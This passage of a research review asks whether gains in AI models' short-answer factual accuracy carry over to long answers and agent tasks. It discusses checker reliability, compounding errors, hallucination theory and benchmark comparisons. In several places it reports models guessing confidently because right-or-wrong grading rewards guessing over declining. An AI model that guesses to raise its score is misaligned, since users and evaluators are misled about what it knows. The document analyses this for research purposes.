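Models make errors of this kind mainly in longer text, because a one-word answer leaves little room for them. Claim-by-claim scores tend to miss these errors, so the scores can make short-answer gains appear to carry over to long answers more fully than they do.

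### How often the checkers are wrong

Amatya and colleagues also tested VeriScore's individual verdicts. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of six models, without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of these were not claims. Where the two agreed on whether the search results supported a claim, VeriScore's verdicts were correct for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

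About a third of the rejected claims therefore had support in the search results that VeriScore used. Others may have been true even though those results didn't support them. VeriScore accepted about 35% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. As a rough illustration, if the audit's rates held for those biographies, the share of claims with support would be 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 57%.

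A checker can wrongly reject a claim because it cuts off the evidence too early. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a comparison of two systems for answering questions from documents, two annotators found support for 14 claims that the automatic scorer had rejected. All 14 had evidence passages longer than the scorer's limit of 1,500 characters. For 13 of the claims, some key terms appeared only after that limit.

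Other checkers are too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims from generated reports against excerpts from the cited sources. A language model judging the same claims agreed with them on 69%. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher did not consider fully supported. So an automatic precision score may be too low or too high, depending on the checker.

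People don't always agree with each other either. When Song and colleagues had three people check the same 50 claims against search results, all three agreed on 82% of them. For *DEER* (2025), two evaluators judged whether a cited document supported a claim, and their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts checking claims in AI-written news for *NewsBench* (2026) reached only 0.39 on a similar scale. They differed mostly over how strict to be, such as how much evidence it takes to say that "most states" hold some view of the UN Security Council. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts checked the same five claims against the same research abstracts and still could not agree.

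### Research reports

Two annotators can agree and still be wrong, since both can overlook the same error. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists with PhD-level expertise on claims whose status was already known. The specialists proposed research questions in fields where they had published. Deep research agents, which search many sources and write long reports with citations, answered the questions. Each specialist then checked a sample of important or risky sentences from the reports.

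A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests. In 120 of the 143 tests, the team had planted an error, such as a reversed cause or an overly general conclusion. In the other 23, the team had confirmed that the cited source supported a narrow statement. Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the tests right. Because most of the tests contained planted errors, this figure is not an estimate of the experts' accuracy on ordinary sentences. But it does show that a single expert's label is a weak standard for judging an automatic checker.

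The experts' accuracy on the hidden tests rose much higher, to 90.9%, over three further rounds in which they saw the verdicts and reasons of progressively stronger checking agents and decided whether to revise their own labels. In the first of these rounds, they changed 22.4% of their answers from wrong to right after seeing a correct agent, and 2.8% from right to wrong after seeing a mistaken one.

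Huang and colleagues used the revised labels to test automatic checkers on 621 sentences from 15 reports. VeriScore was 52.5% accurate and SAFE was 55.9% accurate. Based on the paper's figures, about 59% of the sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would have been more accurate than using either checker. VeriScore marked only 37% of the supported sentences as supported. Evidence for a sentence in a research report is often spread across a paper, and search snippets rarely contain enough of it.

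The team's own agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about details. It reached 83.4% with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, and cost $1.16 per sentence. The comparison probably favours it, because the experts had revised their labels after reading its arguments. But it also agreed with the labels on 84.6% of claims in SciFact, an older scientific dataset that it was not used to create.

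A checker that works tolerably well on biographies may therefore be nearly useless on an agent's report. If a model improves on SimpleQA but its reports get the same VeriScore as before, that is very weak evidence that the improvement didn't carry over.

### What paired comparisons can fix

Defenders of claim-by-claim scoring can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that studying transfer depends more on differences between models than on exact scores. If two models answer the same prompts, and the same checker scores both in one session, much of the error affects them equally.

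Amatya and colleagues scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts and found a difference of 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 5.0. The 2.7-point gain they had first measured for FactAlign, another of the five training methods, could therefore have been noise. They then scored FactAlign's published model and its untrained base together on 190 prompts. The gain was again 2.7 points, but the interval was now 1.3 to 4.2. When they replaced web search with Wikipedia, the gain was 3.1 points, so this result did not depend on the evidence source. Using a newly generated version of the LongFact prompts shifted the absolute scores of identical models by about 19 points, so scores from different papers can hardly be compared.

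Many wrong verdicts can also average out over a whole answer. *TriQua* reports a correlation of about 0.88 between VeriScore's precision scores and human scores on 157 ChatGPT biographies. That is good evidence that VeriScore can separate better biographies from worse ones, although one model wrote them all.

False rejections are less worrying for the same reason. They make precision too low for both models, but if they are equally common in both, the comparison still ranks the models correctly. Pairing does not correct for errors that depend on what the models write. Suppose that 80% of the claims made by each of two models are true, and that a checker rejects all the false ones. It accepts 95% of true claims about well-known facts and 60% of true claims about obscure ones. A model that writes only about well-known facts gets a precision of 76%. One that divides its claims equally between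 the two kinds gets 62%, though it is just as accurate. Training that makes a model more willing to offer obscure facts could therefore appear to make it less factual, however many prompts the researchers use.

### What a transfer study should report

If a study finds that training raised SimpleQA accuracy by 10 points and F1@K on biographies by 1 point, the 1-point gain could reflect more precise but shorter answers, or more claims of the same quality. Amatya and colleagues ask that future studies report claim counts, abstention rates and scores that take relevance into account. Studies also need to report precision and recall separately and state how they scored answers that contained no claims.

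The study should report *K*, the evidence source, the claim extractor and the judge, and keep them the same before and after training. Repeating the main comparison with a second evidence source would show whether the result depends on the first. A human check of accepted and rejected claims would also help show this, with results reported separately for each model because an average could hide a checker that is harsher on one of them. For research reports, the checker should also be tested on some claims with known answers.

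A report that gains did not carry over also needs a confidence interval calculated from paired answers. If the 1-point gain has an interval from −1 to 3, the study has ruled out a long-form gain close to 10 points on that measure. An interval from −9 to 11 includes a 10-point gain, so "no significant improvement" would only mean that the test was too small to rule one out.

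## Theoretical reasons for and against transfer

Even with perfect scoring, a researcher would need some idea of how much a given gain on short questions ought to improve long answers. The simplest argument for expecting a large improvement treats a long answer as a series of short ones. If each of *n* claims has the same chance *p* of being right, and errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{no errors})=p^{\,n},\qquad \text{expected errors}=n(1-p).$$

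For an answer with 30 claims, increasing *p* from 0.97 to 0.99 raises the chance of an error-free answer from 40% to 74% and lowers the expected number of errors from 0.9 to 0.3. A two-point gain on short questions would therefore become a 34-point gain in the chance of an error-free biography. Factual precision would still rise by only two points, because it is an average over claims.

Compounding makes small gains valuable only when a model is already right nearly all the time. If *p* rises from 0.70 to 0.80, expected errors fall from 9 to 6, but the chance of an error-free answer rises only from 0.002% to 0.12%.

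### When errors are not independent

The formula for expected errors holds however the errors are distributed, but the formula for error-free answers holds only if errors are independent. At an average accuracy of 97%, the share of 30-claim answers without errors could be anywhere from 10%, if no answer contains more than one error, to 97%, if every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. At 99% accuracy, the range is 70% to 99%. Raising accuracy from 97% to 99% therefore adds 34 points to the share of error-free answers if errors are independent, but only two points if they are completely clustered.

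The compounding argument is better known in a version about tokens, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun used in 2023 to argue that models of this kind were doomed to fail on long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token text is correct only 37% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens are easy to predict from the words around them. They separate a small number *k* of key tokens from the rest:

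$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and the two *e* terms are the error rates for key tokens and other tokens. The team cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If *k* grows more slowly than *n*, or stops growing, reliability falls much more slowly than LeCun's argument implies.

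This is a good objection to counting tokens but a weaker one to counting claims. Arbuzov and colleagues include factual claims among the key tokens, and a biography with twice as many dates has about twice as many chances to get a date wrong. They describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured *k* and both error rates on one benchmark.

Their point about clustering does apply to claims. A model that confuses two people may go on to describe the wrong person's career consistently, so that one mistake produces ten false claims. We can't tell from theory alone how common this is. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) derives an upper limit on accumulated error for outputs such as code, where words depend mostly on nearby words. For free-form writing with long-range dependencies, the derivation gives a lower limit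 instead.

An average score per step can also be a poor guide to how errors build up. *Exposure bias* is the mismatch between training, where a model continues correct text, and use, where it continues its own. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), a standard measure of how well a model predicts text had a correlation of 0.9997 with average error per step, but only 0.40 with a measure of accumulated error.

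### Longer runs for agents

The compounding calculation also applies to agents, with steps in place of claims. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and one failure ruins the task, the longest run that an agent completes with success rate *s* is

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At *s* = 0.5, the run is about 69 steps long for *p* = 0.99 and 693 for *p* = 0.999, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the run about ten times as long. Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than one step.

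*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. To complete a 32-step task half the time, an agent needs 97.9% accuracy per step, compared with 98.9% for 64 steps and 99.5% for 128. Each doubling in length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, so scores on a single-step benchmark could level off while the length of tasks agents can complete kept doubling.

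The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout a task and that agents never correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary in which five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

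The models were nearly perfect over many turns at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when each skill was tested separately. They failed when they had to do both and keep track of the total. Their scores on either skill would have predicted much longer runs.

To find out why accuracy fell, the team rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong. They scored only whether the model correctly updated its last total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, evidently because of the conversation's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The team calls this effect, in which a model makes more mistakes when the text it is continuing contains its own mistakes, self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters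 handled long conversations well but still made more errors when the history contained errors.

Self-conditioning could make a short-form gain more valuable, if the gain carries over at all. Suppose a model gets 3% of claims wrong until its first mistake and 15% after that. In 30 claims, it makes 2.1 errors on average. If training cuts both rates to a third, to 1% and 5%, the average falls to 0.46, less than a quarter of the original. Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of an error-free answer, which rises from 40% to 74% with training, because the higher rate applies only after a mistake.

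The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which did no harm in this task but may be impractical in a report whose conclusion depends on its earlier sections. Telling models to recheck the total on every turn was less effective. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks used up the context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

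Adding up numbers is also very different from ordinary agent work. The team read annotated records of failed runs on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell which steps in such tasks were correct.

### A model chooses what to write about

So far we have used the same *p* for the short test and the long answer. But the two may cover different facts, because a benchmark's developers choose the short questions, while the model determines most of what a biography covers. If so, accuracy can differ even when the model is equally reliable on each fact in both formats.

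Long-form precision is the model's average accuracy across different kinds of fact, weighted by how often it writes about each kind. In an invented example, a model writes 30 claims about a scientist and is right about 98% of the well-known facts and 70% of the less familiar ones. The short-answer test asks only about obscure facts, and training raises the model's accuracy on those from 20% to 40%.

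| Model | Well-known claims | Less familiar claims | Obscure claims | Short-test accuracy | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 90.7% |
| After, with the same content | 24 | 5 | 1 | 40% | 91.4% |
| After, with more obscure detail | 20 | 5 | 5 | 40% | 83.7% |

If the model keeps writing about the same things, a 20-point gain on the short test adds less than one point to the biography's precision. If the model also becomes more willing to include obscure details, precision falls by seven points, even though its accuracy has not fallen on any kind of fact. The biography with more obscure details might still be more useful to a historian. SimpleQA's adversarial selection creates this kind of mismatch between the facts tested and the facts a model writes about, because its trainers looked for questions that models got wrong.

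A model can also be more accurate in long answers than in short ones because it has more choice about which facts to include. If asked directly where Ilse Brandvik was born, it must answer or decline, but in a biography it can start with her institute in Bergen and never mention her birthplace. If a model tends to leave out the facts on which it is least reliable, its long answers will be more accurate than you would expect from its score on short-answer tests.

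However, training on short questions may not teach a model to do this. Models rarely stop in the middle of a paragraph to say they don't know something. If a model improved on short questions mainly by getting better at choosing when not to answer, as the cautious model in the earlier example did, little of that gain may carry over.

### Agents can check their work

An agent can fix mistakes that would remain in an answer written in one go. Suppose it gets 1% of its steps wrong, but a check finds and fixes nine out of ten of these errors before they cause harm. The effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the longest task the agent can complete with a 50% chance of success grows from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as if the model itself made a tenth as many errors.

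Searching can reduce the value of better recall. If an agent looks up every prize winner anyway, training it to remember more winners corrects errors the search would have caught. Better recall helps mainly when the agent does not search or has to notice that a page is wrong.

Majumdar proves that occasional checks by a perfect verifier reduce the error that builds up in a long output. Real checks are less reliable, as the failed rechecking in the addition task showed, and open-ended advice may have no verifier. Majumdar classes such advice as unverifiable because the right answer partly depends on matters with no fixed value, such as taste. He concludes that no model can be perfectly reliable at it. But this limit applies to predicting one particular target reply. Two replies about whether to change careers can give different recommendations while both describing the pension rules accurately,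 so better factual recall could still improve the factual parts of advice.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains statistically why models produce false statements. The explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a large collection. The paper proves that generating valid replies is, in a precise sense, at least as hard as recognising them.

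Divide all plausible replies into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now imagine a test in which half of the items are valid replies, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. A reply counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as an "error" otherwise. If err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err<sub>iiv</sub> ("is it valid") is the share of test items it misclassifies, then

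$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to replies above the threshold and their total frequency in the training data. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

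The factor of 2 arises because random errors make up only half of the test. Each error appears there with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model generates any error it rates above the threshold more than twice that often. Valid replies below the threshold also lead to errors. A calibrated model generates low-rated replies as often as they occur in the training data, but each valid one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so most of the low-rated output must be wrong.

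If a person's birthday is missing from the training data and a model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, that probability is 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The model therefore classifies every date as an error, which is wrong only for the true date. That date makes up half of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 1/2. With δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

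A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the inequality because such a model is badly calibrated, so δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable for every model. Their lower bound applies to pretrained models that closely match the training data, and later training can teach a model to abstain.

For facts that follow no pattern, they also extend a result from Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The number of facts seen once is a standard estimate of how many other facts the data missed.

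Later training reduces such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading works against this reduction because it rewards guessing over declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who choose among models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if their two answers disagreed. This cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer guided by accuracy alone would reject the method. The team then added the scoring rule to each question, for example that declining earned half credit, and the method improved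 every model's score. Part of the improvement came from a change to the method. When declining earned nothing, the model now picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

### What this implies for long answers

The bound on facts seen once does not depend on the format of the reply. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles. A model that doesn't know the title will be no better at stating it in a biography. On this account, gaps in a model's knowledge should cause errors in both short and long answers, and training that fills the gaps should help with both.

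The incentive to guess can differ between formats, though. In a biography, a model that doesn't know the dissertation title can leave it out instead of saying "I don't know". Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for the omission, and F1@K often rewards an extra guess until an answer has *K* supported claims. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that model judges tend to favour longer answers even when they contain errors. A developer who penalises wrong answers to short questions and rewards long answers for their detail could therefore end up with a model that declines to name the dissertation when asked but invents a title in a biography.

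The theory gives little basis for estimating the size of such an effect. Like response-level accuracy, it counts a long reply as wrong if it contains even one falsehood. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for open-ended writing. Their experiment with stated rules used only short questions, and they point out that users rarely tell a model how confident it should be before answering.

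*Innovation* (2026) questions the definition of truth behind Kalai and Vempala's earlier result, in which a fact is whatever the source documents contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer inequality is less open to this objection because it works with any division of replies into valid ones and errors. The Algorithmic Bridge's review, *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, objects that the idea about rewarding guesses is not new. The journal version describes error penalties as an established idea and presents stating them in the question as its addition.

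The statistical account has more difficulty explaining errors in references to books and articles. Most publications appear several times in the training data, so the bound would allow a low error rate, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such details poorly. If so, counting how often a fact appears in the training data is not enough to predict where errors will occur. Grading incentives don't fully explain guessing either, since models that compete on the same leaderboards differ widely in how often they decline to answer.

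### Predictions that separate the arguments

Experiments can distinguish between these accounts, because they lead to different predictions:

- If errors are independent, the share of error-free answers should be close to *pⁿ*. If they cluster, it should be higher.
- If self-conditioning matters, planting a false statement early in an answer should increase later errors, and correcting it should reduce them.
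- If choice of content causes the gap between formats, the gap should shrink when the prompt specifies which facts a long answer must include.
- If a short-form gain comes from abstention alone, long answers should stay the same unless the model also learns to omit doubtful details.
- If gaps in knowledge cause most errors, the same facts should go wrong in both formats, and teaching a model those facts should improve both.
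- If search and checking repair most mistakes of memory, closed-book gains should help an agent less when it has good tools than when it has none.

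## Comparisons of many models on short and long benchmarks

The easiest way to look for transfer is to use existing scores. Researchers have run many models on both short and long tests, so we can check whether the models that lead on one also lead on the other. A rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both tests, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if one order doesn't help predict the other.

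### HalluLens

*HalluLens* allows a fairer comparison of short and long answers than most benchmarks, because both sets of prompts come from the same collection of about 45,000 Wikipedia articles. For the short test, Bang and colleagues sorted articles into ten levels by how central they are to Wikipedia, a rough guide to how often their content appears in training data. They drew 500 articles from each level and had a language model write one question per article. The long test has 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph in response, such as describing the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. The team scored these answers by checking each claim against Wikipedia.

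A third test consists of questions about things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* or a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. The score is the share of replies that treat the invented thing as real, so lower is better.

The team tested 13 models, most of them from 2024. These seven show where the rankings agree and where they don't:

| Model | Short: correct | Short: declined | Long: precision | Long: F1@32 | Invented: treated as real |
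|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 4% | 71% | 76% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 20% | 52% | 60% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 57% | 57% | 62% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 24% |
| Mistral Nemo | 24% | 1% | 38% | 48% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18% | 64% | 65% | 59% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 83% | 45% | 51% | 13% |

GPT-4o ranks first on both Wikipedia tests, but the order of the other models differs between the two. Mistral Nemo ranks sixth of the 13 models on correct short answers and last on long-form precision. Claude 3 Haiku ranks tenth on correct short answers and second on long-form precision.

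Haiku scored low on short questions mostly because it left many unanswered. When it did answer, it was right 49% of the time, about twice as often as Nemo. It seems to have been selective in its long answers too, since its recall was lower than Nemo's (59% against 67%) but its precision was far higher.

Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B and got about ten percentage points more of the short questions right. Out of every 100 questions, it attempted 80 instead of 48 and gave about 40 wrong answers instead of 18. Despite its higher share of correct short answers, its precision in long answers was slightly lower than the older model's. Its F1@32 rose because it wrote more supported claims. It was also much more likely to treat an invented name as real.

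The models also declined to answer far less often when asked for long answers. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 83% to 23%, and Haiku's from 64% to 9%. This is consistent with the effect of format that theory predicts, but the long test also had easier topics, because Bang and colleagues left out the five most obscure levels to get enough answers to score. These figures therefore don't show how much of the drop is due to length.

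### The FACTS suite

Google's FACTS suite covers newer models and separates the sources of knowledge more clearly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* scores 15 models on closed-book questions, questions answered using search, long answers based on supplied documents, and questions about images.

The 2,104 closed-book questions come from topics that users had shown interest in, and the team kept only questions that none of five open models could answer. The 1,884 search questions often take several steps to answer. One example is finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Every model uses the same search engine. In the document test, an answer fails if it contains a single claim that the document does not support, or if it is too vague to meet the request.

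OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored about the same on closed-book questions (57.1 and 55.8), but on the document test o3 scored 36.2 and GPT-5 scored 69.6. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, closed-book accuracy rose by 13 points and search accuracy by 20, but the document score fell from 74.2 to 69.0. Both document scores have a margin of error of about two points, so the fall is probably real. GPT-5 mini got only 16% of the closed-book questions right and declined to answer 68%, yet it beat o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 on the document test.

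Recall poorly predicts scores on the document test, which is unsurprising because that test supplies the facts. The image questions are a little closer to ordinary long answers, since many need both memory and several sentences. For example, a model might have to identify a Mexican locomotive from a photograph and say when it was introduced. The answer must cover the essential facts and contradict none of them. One description of a mural covered everything required but failed because it gave the artist's signature as white instead of black. Grok 4 ranked third on closed-book questions but 14th on the image questions, because about two thirds of its answers contained a contradiction. It may simply be worse at reading images.

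### How well one ranking predicts another

These rank correlations were calculated from the published scores of all 13 HalluLens models and all 15 FACTS models. A positive number means that models with higher values in the first column tended to do better on the second test.

| Short-answer measure | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HalluLens, share correct | Long-answer precision | 0.49 |
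| HalluLens, share correct | Long-answer F1@32 | 0.60 |
| HalluLens, accuracy over attempted questions | Long-answer precision | 0.62 |
| HalluLens, share correct | Not accepting invented things | 0.05 |
| HalluLens, share declined | Not accepting invented things | 0.82 |
| FACTS, closed-book accuracy | Image questions | 0.54 |
| FACTS, closed-book accuracy | Long answers from documents | 0.28 |
| FACTS, closed-book accuracy | Questions with search | 0.23 |

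Models that do better on short questions tend to write more accurate long answers from memory, but there are many exceptions. With only 13 models, the first figure has a 95% interval of very roughly −0.1 to 0.8, and even that is too narrow because models from the same developer are not independent of each other. The figure also falls to 0.35 when GPT-4o is excluded.

Among the other 12 models, the share of short questions a model declined predicts its long-form precision better (0.68) than the share it got right. This result is only suggestive because it excludes a model after the fact. But it fits Haiku and Nemo, and it suggests that a tendency to hold back can appear in both formats. Llama 3.1 8B is the obvious exception, with the highest refusal rate of all but mediocre long answers.

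Caution matters even more when questions are about invented things. How often a model declines ordinary questions is a good predictor of whether it will describe a bookstore that doesn't exist, while how many facts it knows is almost no help. But some refusals to describe invented things have little to do with knowledge. The Gemma models declined questions about invented medicines because they decline to give information about medicines in general.

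Scoring errors probably weaken some of the correlations, because noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero. On 320 answers that people had labelled, the two judges chosen for the FACTS document test were poor at spotting unsupported ones (F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.50). The judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, also came second and third on the test. The test used judges from two developers because models tend to favour their own output, but each judge still supplied half of its own score. HalluLens has a similar weakness, since Llama 3.1 405B checked every model's claims, including its own.

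The search correlation is particularly doubtful because the FACTS search benchmark excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. This removed questions on which that model had an advantage, and it finished last on search. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which probably knows many of the same facts, finished 13th on search but second on closed-book questions.

### Knowing more and guessing more

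A model's share of correct answers can rise while its errors rise too. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark around this problem. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 professional topics, and the prompt tells models that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is

$$\text{Omniscience Index}=100\times\frac{\text{correct}-\text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

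The index deducts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that declined every question would score zero, and only three of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored higher than that.

Grok 4 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, had the highest accuracy, at 39% each. Their hallucination rates, which cover only the questions they did not answer correctly, were 64% and 81%, so Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer correctly, 36%, but had the highest index, 4.8, because it was wrong on only about 31%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had a better index, about −6 compared with −10.

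Jackson and colleagues compared the index with Artificial Analysis's composite score for overall capability and found that general ability didn't predict this restraint. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, two capable open models, scored badly on the index because they guessed so much. The older Llama 3.1 405B scored well, and it was also the model least likely to accept invented things as real in HalluLens. The two short tests are quite different, but they seem to measure the same tendency.

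The hallucination rate can be misleading when accuracy is changing, because its denominator is the number of questions the model doesn't answer correctly, which shrinks as the model learns more. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, yet it is wrong on only 20% of questions, a smaller share than Claude 4.1 Opus got wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 had 79% accuracy on the newer version of the test, so it can't have been wrong on more than 21% of those questions, whatever its hallucination rate. The question sets differ, but the largest possible share of wrong answers has clearly fallen.

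OpenAI ran into the same trade-off with its reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Techzine, a technology news site, reported hallucination rates on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, of 16% for o1, 33% for its successor o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* explains that o3 made more claims, so the number of both accurate and inaccurate claims rose. The effect was minor on SimpleQA. The company expected o4-mini to do worse because small models know less, but it did not know why o3 had changed.

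Later results don't support the general rule some people inferred from this, that reasoning makes models less truthful. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are also reasoning models, and both gave fewer wrong answers than o3 on the closed-book questions in FACTS. GPT-5 got 56% right, compared with 57% for o3, but it declined to answer 13% of the questions, while o3 declined 2%. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 31%, compared with about 41% for o3. Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined, and it was wrong on only about 22% because it answered more questions correctly.

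Some newer models still show this pattern. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. But the later Mythos 5.1 repeated o3's pattern, giving more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A new model can give more of both right and wrong answers, or fewer of both, so a gain in correct answers needs to be read alongside the number of wrong ones.

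### What developers report about longer answers

Developers could settle much of this by publishing short-form scores next to error rates from ordinary use. The figures that OpenAI has released are hard to combine:

| Model | Short answers | Longer answers or conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8% (FACTS, closed-book) | 1.1% incorrect claims; 7.3% of responses with a major error |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% (FACTS, closed-book) | 1.5% incorrect claims; 8.8% of responses with a major error |
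| GPT-5.2 | – | 0.8% incorrect claims; 5.8% of responses with a major error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% (BrowseComp, with search) | 12.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% (BrowseComp, with search) | 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark |

The conversation figures for the first three models come from prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT use, and Aigazine, a news site, took them from OpenAI's system card. They apply to the "Thinking" versions, which may not match the settings used for FACTS. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both kinds of test, as we would expect if accuracy on short answers carried over to conversations. But only two models here have results on both tests, and a rank correlation on two models is always 1 or −1. At least six models would be needed to make the correlation worth calculating.

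The last two rows come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model. Astra and Sol have nearly the same BrowseComp scores, but Astra's reported hallucination rate is about two thirds lower. If OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark is sound, Astra's answers improved in a way that a short-answer search test did not detect. There is considerable doubt about the benchmark, however. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the published rates changed during the launch, from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for Sol, and then changed back. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the altered ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers complained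 that the system card gave barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of items.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes its section on hallucinations to a different test. OpenAI used conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and counted how often Astra made any error or repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially at low reasoning settings.

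These are real requests, which is a great advantage over LongFact. But choosing conversations where an earlier model failed favours its successor. Even an unchanged model would do better if it answered its flagged requests again, because some of the original errors were due to chance. This could account for part of Astra's lead if many of the flags came from users of Sol, but it would matter less if they came from users of older models. The section includes no short-answer test, so it can't show whether the improvement came with better recall.

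Developers also choose which comparisons to publish. The Astra announcement gives rival models' scores on many benchmarks but leaves their hallucination entries blank. The scores it reports are the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis is independent, but the accuracy figure for Fable 5.2 and the low hallucination rates for Gemini 4 come from its short questions, so they don't show how accurate those models are in long answers.

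### General ability and search

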